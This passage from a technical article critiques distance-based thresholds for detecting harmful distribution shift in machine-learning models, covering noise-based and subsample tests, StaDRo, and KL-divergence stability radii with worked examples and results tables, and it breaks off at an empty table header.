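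The distance can also be zero when every item's nearest neighbour has changed. Suppose four items, A, B, C and D, are at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and B and C trade places. The set of numbers is still {0, 1, 3, 7}, so the distance is exactly zero. But A's nearest neighbour is now C instead of B, and the other three items also have new nearest neighbours, so recall is 0. In the tumour example, something similar would happen if the fifth hospital's tumour patches got the embeddings that normal patches used to get, and vice versa. With equal numbers of both, the overall distribution of embeddings would look the same, so the dataset would pass any threshold on this distance even though the classifier got nearly everything wrong.

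The distance threshold defines a ball around the reference distribution, with the same radius in every direction. Adding noise tests only one path outward from the centre, and the true robustness boundary may be much closer in some directions and much farther away in others. Random noise moves each point independently, while a new scanner tends to move many points the same way and a change in class proportions moves none of them. Choosing a stricter recall limit shrinks the radius equally in every direction, which reduces false clearances but increases false alarms.

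### Noisy copies share the reference's sampling error

The threshold also has a statistical flaw, at least when the tester uses energy distance as in the example. The tester sets it using noisy copies of the reference items, but a candidate dataset is a new sample, so it would differ from the reference by chance even if it came from the same distribution.

The size of this chance difference is easy to calculate. Let μ be the average distance between two random points of the distribution, and let the datasets contain n and m points. If the averages include each point's zero distance to itself, the expected squared energy distance between two samples from the same distribution is:

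μ (1/n + 1/m)

With 1,000 points in each dataset and μ = 1, this comes to 0.002. A threshold of 0.001 on that scale, the value in Betthauser and colleagues' illustration, would reject a typical dataset that had not shifted. In the four-point example, a set of four random draws with replacement from 0, 1, 3 and 7 has an expected squared distance from the reference of 2.875 / 4, or about 0.72, which is 14 times that example's threshold.

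Leaving out the zero distances removes this excess on average, but individual samples still vary. A tester could also split the reference data in two, add noise to one half and measure its distance from the other. The threshold would then include ordinary sampling variation as well as the tolerated noise. For this to work, the two halves should be the same sizes as the datasets in the final comparison.

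A threshold can be badly wrong if it is set using samples of different sizes from those compared in use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that compares the average embedding of 500 approved pieces of an agent's reasoning with the average of the latest 100. Its designers considered setting the threshold by splitting the approved set into halves. With halves of 250, the chance variation is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, but in use it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. As a result, a threshold that should have flagged 5% of normal batches flagged about 90%. The designers replaced it with one based on repeated samples of 500 and 100.

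### A threshold without a performance criterion

Betthauser and colleagues' other algorithm, the *Subsample Shift Test*, avoids this problem because sampling variation is all that its threshold measures. It works as follows:

1. Draw two random subsamples from the reference embeddings and measure the distance between them. Repeat this to get a list of reference distances.
2. Draw one subsample from the reference and one of the same size from the candidate, and measure the distance between them. Repeat this to get a list of candidate distances.
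3. Compare the two lists with a statistical test, and report a shift if they are unlikely to have come from the same distribution.

In the experiments, each list had 15 distances between subsamples of 1,000 points, and a t-test at the 0.05 level compared the averages of the two lists. Betthauser and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 20 times, took the majority decision, and called the share of runs that agreed with it the *fit score*. A fit score of 1.0 means that all 20 runs gave the same answer, which shows that the answer is stable but not that it correctly predicts harm to the model's performance.

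This test needs much less computation. With local energy distance, a run on the satellite-image data took about two seconds. The test uses no performance criterion, so it is a form of two-sample test and not a robustness-boundary test. Betthauser and colleagues suggest adjusting its sensitivity by changing the subsample size, the distance or the decision threshold, but users can't tell from any of these settings how much performance would be lost.

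The number of subsamples also affects the result. Two finite datasets always differ a little, even when they come from the same distribution, so the average candidate distance will nearly always differ slightly from the average reference distance. The t-test will usually miss such a small difference with 15 distances in each list, but will detect it with enough distances. The tester can draw as many subsamples as computing time allows without collecting new data.

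*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) shows that a threshold based only on normal variation can flag harmless shifts and miss harmful ones. The researchers tested a radio channel estimation model under several simulated conditions, and counted it as degraded if its mean squared error exceeded 1.5 times its value under the reference condition. They set two shift detectors to flag 5% of batches from the reference condition. One detector monitored the network's internal activations and flagged 59% of batches from a new condition in which the error was only 0.99 to 1.09 times the reference value. The other monitored the inputs and flagged 43% of batches from another harmless condition, but only 13% from one where the model did badly.

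Averaging over five batches raised the detectors' alarm rates on harmless batches to 60% and 53%, because more data made the harmless shifts easier to detect. With the same averaging, a monitor that instead estimated the model's error flagged 96% of the degraded batches and 8% of the harmless ones.

### Thresholds from measured errors

Developers can measure the model's errors on labelled datasets at various distances from the reference, instead of adding noise and checking neighbours. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) did this for models that forecast share prices. It extends SafeML, an earlier method that measures the distance between the cumulative distributions of the training data and the data in use.

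The StaDRo robustness test starts by dividing the validation data into consecutive stretches. For each stretch, the tester measures the model's forecasting error and the stretch's Wasserstein distance from the training data. For one-dimensional data, this distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. The tester then fits a quadratic curve to error as a function of distance. The threshold is the distance at which this curve reaches the largest acceptable error, and a new stretch of data passes if its distance is no greater than the threshold.

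For Google shares, Akram and colleagues allowed a root mean square error of 500, which corresponded to a distance threshold of about 1,630. Eight stretches of 70 points passed the distance test, with errors from 25 to 284, and three failed, with errors from 620 to 1,287. For JP Morgan shares, the error limit was 8.5. Ten stretches passed, with errors of at most 7.2, and three failed, with errors of at least 10.4. For all 24 stretches, the test correctly predicted whether the error would exceed the limit.

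This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the stretches cover most of the validation data used to fit the curve. Shares whose prices showed no shift between training and validation were also excluded. The result depends on the chosen error limit too. Among the JP Morgan stretches, one at a distance of 67 had an error of 7.2, while another at a distance of 79 had an error of 3.3. If the limit had been 5, no distance threshold could have classified both correctly.

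The companion measure, StaDRe, gives a reliability score to a single input instead of a verdict on a dataset. It groups similar stretches of the training data into clusters and finds the cluster c to which the new input x belongs. If e is the mean squared error on members of that cluster, f is the Wasserstein distance and O is a series of zeros, then:

StaDRe(x) = (2 − e − f(c, x) / f(c, O)) / 2

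The score is 1 if the model forecasts the cluster perfectly and x is at zero distance from it, and falls as the forecast error or the distance grows. A user would still have to decide what score is high enough.

SafeML's users had to find a distance threshold themselves. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to set one from a classifier's mistakes. They first calculate how many inputs are needed to detect a difference reliably. They then measure how far the misclassified test points lie from the training data, use that distance as a starting threshold, and raise it in small steps while counting how many bad and good batches it flags.

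They tested this on classifiers that identified driving styles in a simulator, using batches of 120 inputs. Misclassified points lay farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. With one classifier and distance measure, for example, the distances were 0.083 for misclassified points and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. Three of the four distance measures gave usable thresholds for moderate drivers, but all did much worse for dangerous drivers. The measured distance also changed with the number of inputs, so a threshold for batches of 120 may not suit batches of 1,000.

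Farhad and colleagues counted a batch as good if the classifier got 80% of the inputs right and as bad if it got them all wrong. They chose this extreme contrast to keep false alarms low, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for a robustness boundary. For example, a clinic that requires 88% accuracy needs to distinguish 90% from 85%. Three years later, *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge for this family of methods.

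Predicting accuracy as a number makes it possible to choose the limit afterwards. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, created many synthetic datasets for which they knew the labels. They measured a classifier's accuracy on each one, along with its Fréchet distance from the training data. This distance compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of two sets of embeddings:

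FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Accuracy tended to be lower on the more distant datasets, so the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance. They also trained a small neural network that takes the candidate dataset's mean and covariance as additional inputs. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes later work that does the same with other distance measures, including maximum mean discrepancy.

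A tester can get a distance threshold by solving the fitted line for distance. If predicted accuracy at distance d is 95 − 2d per cent, a requirement of 88% gives a threshold of (95 − 88) / 2 = 3.5. If measured accuracy was sometimes four points below the line, a cautious tester would require a prediction of 92%, which lowers the threshold to 1.5. This method sets the threshold using the accuracy that the user cares about, rather than neighbour recall. However, the line is only as reliable as the synthetic datasets, and it may be badly wrong for a candidate dataset that has shifted in a way none of them did.

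The noise test could measure accuracy instead of neighbour recall, since Betthauser and colleagues let users substitute another measure. The reference data have labels, so the tester can pass the noisy embeddings to the classifier and count its mistakes. In a similar experiment, Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, added Gaussian noise at 51 levels, from 0 to 0.5, to the embeddings of 26 sentence models. At each level he measured how much the embeddings had changed and how accurately a simple classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

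Three measures of change tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.94. But with a fixed alarm threshold of 5% on each measure, Procrustes distance reached the threshold at an average noise level of 0.04, and the other two at 0.12 and 0.14. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, Procrustes distance raised an alarm in roughly 40% of cases and the others in about 7%.

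Raju concludes that Procrustes distance is too sensitive. The near-equal correlations suggest that much of the problem comes from using the same 5% threshold for measures with different scales. Setting a separate threshold for each measure, at the point where accuracy becomes unacceptable, would avoid this. However, none of the three measures could serve as the distance in the Perturbation Shift Test, because they compare embeddings of the same sentences before and after a change, and a candidate dataset has no such pairs.

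## Whether the noise-based threshold tracks real losses of performance

Betthauser and colleagues tried their two tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and four WILDS datasets, and reported the model's performance beside each result. They ran the noise-based test only on MNIST and on PovertyMap, where the model estimates wealth from satellite images. For that test, their tables support much less than they conclude, which is that both tests detect shifts that affect the model and that detection generally becomes more likely as the loss of performance grows.

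### Eight verdicts from the noise-based test

Besides MNIST's ordinary test set, Betthauser and colleagues used two artificial shifts. For both, they divided the ten digits at random into two groups. In the milder shift, they kept only 10% of one group in the training set and only 10% of the other in the test set. In the extreme shift, they removed those digits completely, so the training and test sets had no digits in common.

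| Reference → candidate | Threshold | Distance | Distance ÷ threshold | Loss of performance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training set → itself | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.000 | No shift |
| MNIST training set → ordinary test set | 0.60 | 2.43 | 4.1 | 0.010 | Shift |
| MNIST, changed class proportions | 0.60 | 4.79 | 8.0 | 0.089 | Shift |
| MNIST, disjoint classes | 0.62 | 6.65 | 10.7 | 0.999 | Shift |
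| PovertyMap training set → itself | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.000 | No shift |
| PovertyMap training set → test set, familiar countries | 0.71 | 3.19 | 4.5 | 0.041 | Shift |
| PovertyMap training set → test set, new countries | 0.72 | 6.34 | 8.8 | 0.063 | Shift |
| PovertyMap test set, familiar countries → test set, new countries | 1.22 | 6.40 | 5.2 | 0.022 | Shift |

The test rejected all six pairs of different datasets and accepted a dataset only when comparing it with itself, at distance zero. It rejected both MNIST's ordinary test set, which the classifier classifies with 98.4% accuracy, and a set of digits that the classifier had never seen. Rejecting the MNIST test set is a false alarm for a user who tolerates a five-point loss of accuracy.

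Any threshold between zero and 2.4 would have produced these eight verdicts, so they provide very little evidence about where the threshold should be. They show that the test can reject a damaging shift, but not that its boundary accepts any harmless shift. WILDS was also unlikely to contain harmless shifts, because Koh and colleagues chose its datasets for shifts that reduce performance.

Sampling error probably accounts for some of the rejections. Betthauser and colleagues don't specify which distance they used for these rows, but the values are close to the local energy distances reported for the same pairs in the Subsample Shift Test (about 3.0, 5.1 and 7.3 for the three MNIST shifts). In that test, two random subsamples of 1,000 digits from the same training set had a local energy distance of about 2.8, more than four times the noise threshold of 0.60, although nothing had shifted. The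 comparison is inexact because the noise-based test used larger samples, which tend to have smaller distances.

Results for PovertyMap's familiar countries support the same conclusion. The local energy distance was 3.76 to 3.92 between subsamples of the training set, and 3.88 to 4.00 between those subsamples and the test set. The Subsample Shift Test barely distinguished these ranges, reporting a shift in 11 of 20 runs. In the noise-based test, the same test set's distance was 4.5 times the threshold. Most of that distance is probably the distance between any two samples, which the noisy copies don't include.

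The threshold for PovertyMap also rose from about 0.7 to 1.22 when the familiar-country test set replaced the training set as the reference. The test set seems to be much smaller, and a smaller reference set tends to raise the threshold. If so, the threshold depended on the number of reference images, even though the model and its tolerance for error were the same.

### Large distances with small losses

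The Subsample Shift Test covered more datasets, and its results show how distance relates to loss. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile ranges of energy distances between subsamples of 1,000.

| Reference → candidate | Within the reference | Reference to candidate | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary test set | 0.03 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.010 |
| MNIST, changed class proportions | 0.02–0.03 | 1.94–2.02 | 0.089 |
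| MNIST, disjoint classes | 0.02–0.03 | 1.36–1.43 | 0.999 |
| CivilComments | 0.05–0.07 | 8.95–9.88 | 0.079 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.05–0.09 | 8.82–9.33 | 0.484 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 0.03 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.202 |
| PovertyMap, familiar countries | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.041 |
| PovertyMap, new countries | 0.04–0.05 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.063 |
| PovertyMap, familiar → new countries | 0.00 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.022 |

On MNIST, changed class proportions gave a distance of about 2.0 and a performance loss of 0.089. Disjoint classes gave a smaller distance, about 1.4, but a loss of 0.999. The classifier couldn't classify the disjoint digits correctly because it had never learned to predict their labels, and energy distance doesn't use labels. Local energy distance ranked the two shifts in the right order.

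Camelyon17 and CivilComments both had distances of about 9 from their reference data, but the tumour classifier on Camelyon17 lost six times as much performance as the toxic-comment classifier on CivilComments. The distance for OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules, was about a hundred times smaller than for CivilComments, yet the performance loss was two and a half times as large.

Comparisons between datasets need some caution because each dataset has its own model and embeddings, so a distance of 9 may mean different things for tissue and for text. This also applies to the two artificial MNIST shifts, because Betthauser and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each. Dividing by the ordinary distance within the reference makes the distances more comparable, but the mismatch remains, with the comments about 150 times as far away as usual and the molecules about three times. The losses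 are not all in the same unit either. WILDS scores the molecules by average precision and PovertyMap by correlation, so a loss of 0.063 on PovertyMap is not 6.3 points of accuracy.

Another problem is that the reference scores come from the training data, on which models usually do better than on new data of the same kind. The molecule model scored 0.474 on its training set and 0.272 on the test set. Koh and colleagues measured 0.344 for a standard model on new molecules without the shift, and 0.272 with it. If the two models are comparable, about 0.13 of the 0.20 drop comes from overfitting and only 0.07 from the shift.

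Overfitting can also explain why a larger distance came with a smaller loss of performance within PovertyMap, where all three pairs share one model and one set of embeddings. The distance from familiar to new countries was about eight times the distance from the training set to the familiar-country test set, but performance fell only about half as much (0.022 against 0.041). The model does better on images it trained on than on similar images from the same countries, and the distance between the two sets of images can't measure that advantage. Testers should therefore measure M(P), the reference performance, on data the model did not train on.

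### Distance and harm in later studies

Comparing several shifts for one model avoids most of these problems. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish C and C++ functions that have a security flaw from their repaired versions. They measured how far each new function was from the nearest training example.

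Distance was informative for single functions. Accuracy fell from 83.4% in the nearest tenth of the test functions to 47.9% in the farthest tenth. For whole datasets, distance put the two largest losses in the wrong order. Flaws disclosed in a later year had the largest average distance (0.705) and an accuracy of 57.4%. Functions from unfamiliar software projects were closer (about 0.65), but accuracy on them was only 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

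Ievtushenko and colleagues explain this by the direction of movement. Repaired functions from new projects had moved towards the flawed functions in the training data, so the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of them. They conclude that a large distance is necessary for severe degradation but not sufficient. Their results by type of flaw don't fit the claim that it is necessary. "Use after free" errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, had a moderate average distance of 0.566 but the lowest accuracy of any type, 54.2%.

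Distances between raw inputs can go wrong for a simpler reason, as Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found for two general-purpose forecasting models applied to road traffic. These models subtract the mean of the recent readings and divide by their standard deviation before making a forecast, then reverse both steps. For a forecaster f of this kind, any constant b and any a > 0:

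f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

If every past and future reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error stays the same. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings is |b|, so a distance threshold on the readings would reject this shift whenever |b| exceeds the threshold, even though the shift does not increase the error.

In three traffic datasets, Bishi and colleagues compared weekdays with weekends, rush hour with quieter hours, and one group of sensors with another. Forecasts were at least as good after the shift in seven of the nine comparisons. In one dataset, the error rose by as much as 29% on weekends, although that shift had the smallest distance of the dataset's three. Using embeddings avoids this mismatch between distance and error only to the extent that the model has already discarded information irrelevant to its task.

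A distance also doesn't show whether the new data are harder or easier for the model. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about total variation, another measure of the difference between distributions, which grows in either case. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of programs that recognise AI-written text, used three distances to measure how far the embeddings of text from various language models were from those of ChatGPT's text. By all three, the programs' performance tended to fall less on text from the more distant models.

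The best evidence that distance tracks losses of accuracy comes from *TabMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026). *TabMF* trained two networks to turn an entire table of data into a single embedding, and applied them to nine real shifts in tabular data. The distance between the embeddings before and after each shift had rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 with the loss of accuracy. But the networks also take the labels as input, and a tester who had labels for the candidate dataset could measure the model's accuracy directly. Other ways of embedding the same tables gave correlations from −0.15 to 0.85, so the result depends heavily on the embedding.

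### Signals from the reference embeddings alone

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) looked for signs of robustness in the shape of the reference embeddings, without using any candidate data. They saved versions of an image classifier throughout its training on CIFAR-10. For each version, they linked every image to its nearest neighbours of the same class and calculated, among other things, the complexity of the resulting graph. Versions with simpler graphs were more accurate on shifted images, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between complexity and accuracy.

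Much cruder measures did as well. The average length of the embeddings had a correlation of −0.91, and a measure of how unevenly they spread over different directions reached 0.93. All of these measures may mostly track training progress, since the version with the best accuracy on one set of new photographs was also the latest one compared, from epoch 199. Selecting by a second measure, based on how much neighbouring images share the same neighbours, gave the version from epoch 60, which scored 71.3% on those photographs, compared with 89.8% for the best version.

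The method may help developers choose between versions of a model. It can't predict whether a model will perform worse on a particular new dataset, because its score is calculated only from reference data and is therefore the same for every new dataset. Hazratian and Zia present their combined score as a way to rank versions from one training run, not as a prediction of accuracy.

### Agreement between runs and the size of the sample

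The fit score of the Subsample Shift Test is the share of its 20 runs that agree with the majority. Betthauser and colleagues present this score as the confidence of the decision, but it measures how repeatable the decision is. All 20 runs draw on the same two datasets and use the same distance, so they share any error that comes from the datasets or the distance.

Two distances can give opposite results on the same data, both with high fit scores. On MNIST's ordinary test set, local energy distance indicated a shift in all 20 runs, for a fit score of 1.00, while ordinary energy distance indicated no shift in 16 of the 20, for a fit score of 0.80. On PovertyMap's familiar countries, the distance based on persistence diagrams indicated a shift in 18 runs, while energy distance indicated no shift in 16.

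A fit score can be perfect because the test has failed. When the reference was PovertyMap's familiar-country test set, every distance within the reference was zero, probably because the set has only about 1,000 images and each random subsample of 1,000 was the complete set. With no variation in the reference, almost any other dataset would look shifted. All 20 runs agreed on a shift, and the performance loss was 0.022.

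Larger samples make smaller shifts detectable, because chance differences shrink while the real difference stays the same. In squared energy distance, a chance difference of 0.002 between samples of 1,000 shrinks to 0.0002 between samples of 10,000. A real shift of 0.001 is half the chance difference in the smaller samples and five times that in the larger ones, although the model loses the same amount of accuracy in both cases.

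Betthauser and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the proportions of the digits at random and ran the test 100 times for each sample size. Larger samples often revealed even the smallest shifts. In the same experiment, accuracy fell as the class proportions moved further apart, so distance did track loss of performance within this one family of shifts. Rabanser and colleagues found a similarly strong effect of sample size for slight rotations, displacements and enlargements of images. Their best method never detected these changes with 20 images or fewer, but detected them in 93% of trials with 10,000.

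More recent work often still treats detecting a shift as success. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on aerial photographs and applied them to two other collections. They ran detectors from two software libraries on groups of 16, 32 and 64 new photographs, and detection generally improved with group size. A Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distribution curves, was reliable even with 16 images, while a test based on Hellinger distance needed larger groups. Detectors that judged one image at a time were faster but much weaker, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

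Every shift in this study reduced accuracy, by 4.6 to 13.8 points depending on the classifier and the collection, so the detection rates can't be used to measure how often these tools would raise an alarm over a harmless change. A user who can tolerate a five-point loss would consider the smallest of these losses harmless, but Almansour and Tonguz count an alarm over it as a correct detection.

### Adjusting the sensitivity

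Betthauser and colleagues say that testers can respond to unwanted alarms by changing the subsample size, the distance or the decision threshold, and can use the fit score to check that the sensitivity is right.

In the paper's own results, distance relative to the noise threshold carried some information about loss of performance. As a rough check, suppose a user accepts a loss of 0.05 on whichever score applies. Multiplying every noise threshold by six would then make all six verdicts on different datasets correct, because the three pairs with acceptable losses lie at 4.1 to 5.2 times their thresholds and the three with larger losses lie at 8.0 to 10.7 times.

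The adjustment fails for slightly different margins, because no common factor gives the right decisions at either 0.03 or 0.07. With a margin of 0.03, the test would have to reject PovertyMap's familiar countries (loss 0.041) at 4.5 times the threshold but accept the move from familiar to new countries (loss 0.022) at 5.2 times. With a margin of 0.07, it would have to accept new countries (loss 0.063) at 8.8 times but reject the changed digit proportions (loss 0.089) at 8.0 times. Six pairs from two datasets are also too few to suggest that a factor of six would work elsewhere.

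Replacing local energy distance with ordinary energy distance in the Subsample Shift Test has similar effects. It removes the alarms for MNIST's ordinary test set and PovertyMap's familiar countries, which suits a user with a margin of 0.05. For a user with a margin of 0.03, however, the PovertyMap alarm was correct, so the modified test wrongly clears that dataset.

In each case, the tester can only find the right setting by looking at the losses of performance. The fit score can't replace them, since the runs can agree just as well on a harmless shift as on a harmful one. A tester with labelled examples of past shifts could use them to set the sensitivity, but the threshold would then come from measured losses rather than from the noise.

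### Artificial noise and natural shifts

The noise-based test assumes that a natural shift does about as much damage as random noise that moves the embeddings equally far. *NEO* (2025), a method for adapting image classifiers to new conditions, gives a useful way to describe the difference between the two. It splits the change in the embedding h(x) of an image x from class c, when something degrades the image to x̃, into three parts:

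h(x̃) = h(x) + Δ_G + Δ_c + δ

Here Δ_G is a displacement common to all images, Δ_c is common to the images of one class, and δ is specific to one image. In the experiments, undoing Δ_G did the most to realign the degraded embeddings with the originals. The changes were also mainly in a few coordinates. With altered contrast, for example, the coordinate that changed most was among the same 20 of 768 for 95% of the images.

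Independent Gaussian noise has almost the opposite make-up. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of n embeddings moves their average by only about σ/√n in each coordinate, or σ/100 for 10,000 images. Practically all of the change is therefore δ, spread equally across all coordinates.

Neighbour recall doesn't change when all embeddings shift by the same vector, even if the shift moves many of them across the classifier's decision boundary. A threshold derived from noise therefore has no particular connection to how much such a shift hurts performance.

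*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar structure in agents that learn to play a simple platform game from images. The researchers changed the background, the character's appearance or the number of distracting figures without changing the state of the game. The average and the spread of the embeddings changed mostly along directions in which the training embeddings already varied a lot, and ten directions accounted for nearly all of the change. The researchers then trained agents with noise along those leading directions, in proportion to the variation in each, and the agents performed better on unfamiliar visuals.

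A tester could shape the noise to match the leading directions of the reference embeddings. The noisy copies would then look more like data from a real shift, but the tester would still need to move them all by the same displacement, because the noise alone wouldn't do so.

Noise in internal features can be useful for more limited purposes. *CRISP* (2026), a method for outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, uses Gaussian noise to find the parts of a scan where the model's predictions are unstable, and this improved results on scans from other centres. According to the paper, the noise "is not meant to reproduce every real-world shift". Finding the predictions most likely to change is also easier than calculating how many predictions will be wrong at a new hospital.

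There is more evidence on artificial changes to the images themselves, and it is mixed. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models that label every pixel of a street scene and compared each model's score on artificially degraded images with its score on photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain and darkness. Averaged over 15 artificial changes, the correlation was 0.759. It varied widely for single conditions. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

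Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reached a more negative conclusion in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural differences between datasets. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of natural shifts, since snow and fog have direct artificial counterparts, while many other differences between photo collections don't.

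Both studies compare models with one another, but a distance threshold also depends on the size of each model's losses. If every model lost twice as much performance in real snow as in artificial snow, the losses would be perfectly correlated across models, but a threshold set with artificial snow would still accept photographs on which the model fails.

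## The smallest change in distribution that breaks the criterion

A tester can search all possible changes in distribution for the smallest one that makes the model fail the criterion. The size of that change is a radius around the reference distribution, and the model meets the criterion on every distribution closer than the radius. A threshold found by adding random noise doesn't guarantee this, because random noise is only one kind of change.

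Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this radius the *stability* of a system. Their criterion is a limit t on the expected loss, such as an error rate of 20%, and they measure the size of a change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### The radius and how to calculate it

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a distribution Q from the reference distribution P compares how often each outcome z, here an input with its label, occurs under the two:

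D(Q‖P) = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

The divergence is the average, over data from Q, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under Q divided by its probability under the other distribution. An outcome that is twice as likely under Q therefore contributes log 2. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For continuous data, the average is computed with an integral instead of a sum.

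The stability is the smallest divergence of any distribution on which the expected loss reaches the limit:

I(t) = min { D(Q‖P) : E_Q[loss] ≥ t }

Nobody can check every distribution Q one by one. Fortunately, the problem has an equivalent *dual form* with a single unknown number, λ:

I(t) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { λt − log E_P[exp(λ · loss)] }

To see why, pick any λ ≥ 0 and reweight the reference data so that each example's weight is proportional to exp(λ · loss). Call the result Q_λ. Every distribution Q with a finite divergence then satisfies:

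D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_λ) + λ E_Q[loss] − log E_P[exp(λ · loss)]

The first term on the right is never negative, and E_Q[loss] is at least t for any Q that reaches the limit, so the divergence of such a Q is at least λt − log E_P[exp(λ · loss)] for any λ. If λ gives Q_λ an expected loss of exactly t, the divergence of Q_λ equals this bound, and no damaging distribution can be closer.

The smallest shift in distribution that breaks the criterion makes high-loss examples more common. The tester can find it with a one-dimensional search using only the model's losses on labelled reference data.

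Suppose a classifier gets 10% of reference images wrong and the limit is 20%. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, E_P[exp(λ · loss)] is 0.9 + 0.1e^λ. The expression 0.2λ − log(0.9 + 0.1e^λ) is largest when e^λ = 2.25, where it equals 0.162 − 0.118 = 0.044 nats. The smallest shift that reaches the limit doubles the weight of every misclassified image and multiplies the weight of the others by 8/9. Computing the KL divergence of this shift directly gives the same value: 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) = 0.044.

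A simpler bound that needs no search follows from a lemma in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025). If losses lie between 0 and 1, a shift with divergence D raises the expected loss by at most √(D/2). The increase therefore stays within a tolerance δ as long as the divergence is at most 2δ² nats. In this example that limit is 0.02 nats, less than half the exact radius.

### Choosing the loss instead of the shift

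Researchers more often fix the size of the shift, for example at 0.1 nats, and calculate the worst loss that a shift of that size could cause. Namkoong and colleagues argue that a tolerable loss is much easier to choose than a shift size. They draw a parallel with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. A hidden factor such as a hormone could in principle have explained the link, but it would have had to be unrealistically strong.

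This only postpones the judgement about size. The argument about smoking works because people can tell that the required factor is implausible. But a user whose classifier has a radius of 0.044 nats still has to decide whether real shifts will be larger. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), which defines a similar radius for statistical conclusions, notes that it does not indicate "how likely an adverse perturbation is".

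Stability grew out of work on statistical estimates. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) looks for the nearest distribution on which an estimate, such as the slope of a fitted line, becomes zero. If that distribution's divergence from the original, P, is D, the *s-value* is exp(−D), so a value near 1 means a tiny shift could change the estimate's sign. When the estimate is the average of a quantity Z, the s-value is the minimum of E_P[exp(λZ)] over all λ. Setting Z to loss − t gives exp(−I(t)), which is 0.957 for the example classifier.

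Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest that users who want a fixed warning level treat s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the level should depend on the shifts a user expects. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to 0.51 nats. A classifier with a 10% error rate would avoid the warning only if its user tolerated an error rate of at least 50%, so this level is of little use for setting a robustness boundary.

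### Outside the radius

Suppose half of the reference images are bright and half are dark, and the classifier misclassifies 10% of each kind. At a new hospital, 90% of images are bright and nothing else has changed. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, more than eight times the radius, but the error rate is still 10%.

A candidate inside the radius always meets the criterion, while one outside may or may not. If the tester knew both the radius and the candidate's divergence exactly, rejecting every candidate outside the radius would never produce a false clearance, but it could produce many false alarms.

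The reason is clear from the change in expected loss. If w(z) = q(z)/p(z) is the factor by which each example becomes more or less common, then:

E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] = E_P[(w(z) − 1) · loss(z)]

The loss rises only if the examples that become more common tend to have high losses. The divergence depends on the factors by which examples become more or less common, but not on which examples those factors apply to.

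With a realistic margin, the radius can be very small. The Camelyon17 classifier of Koh and colleagues was 93.2% accurate at its training hospitals, so a five-point margin gives a radius of 0.016 nats. If the share of tumour patches rose from 50% to 60%, the divergence would be at least 0.020 nats, which alone would put a hospital outside the radius, even if the classifier were equally accurate on tumour and normal patches.

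### Allowing only some variables to shift

If every mistake has a loss of 1, the radius depends only on the reference error rate and the limit, so two models with the same accuracy have the same radius, even if one relies on a feature that is about to change. Namkoong and colleagues address this by letting only the distribution of chosen variables Z shift, while the distribution of everything else given Z stays fixed. They train a second model to estimate the expected loss for each value of Z and use these estimates in place of the individual losses in the dual form.

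In the example above, let Z be brightness. The expected loss is 10% for both bright and dark images, so no change in brightness can raise it to 20%, and the radius is infinite. The false alarm disappears, provided that only brightness has changed.

Namkoong and colleagues tried this on a US health survey. They trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. With an error limit of 44%, they calculated each model's radius for shifts in a few core variables, including education, employment and home visits by health workers. The table also shows the radius that follows from the error rate alone.

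| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Radius from error rate alone | Radius for core variables |
|---|---|---|---|
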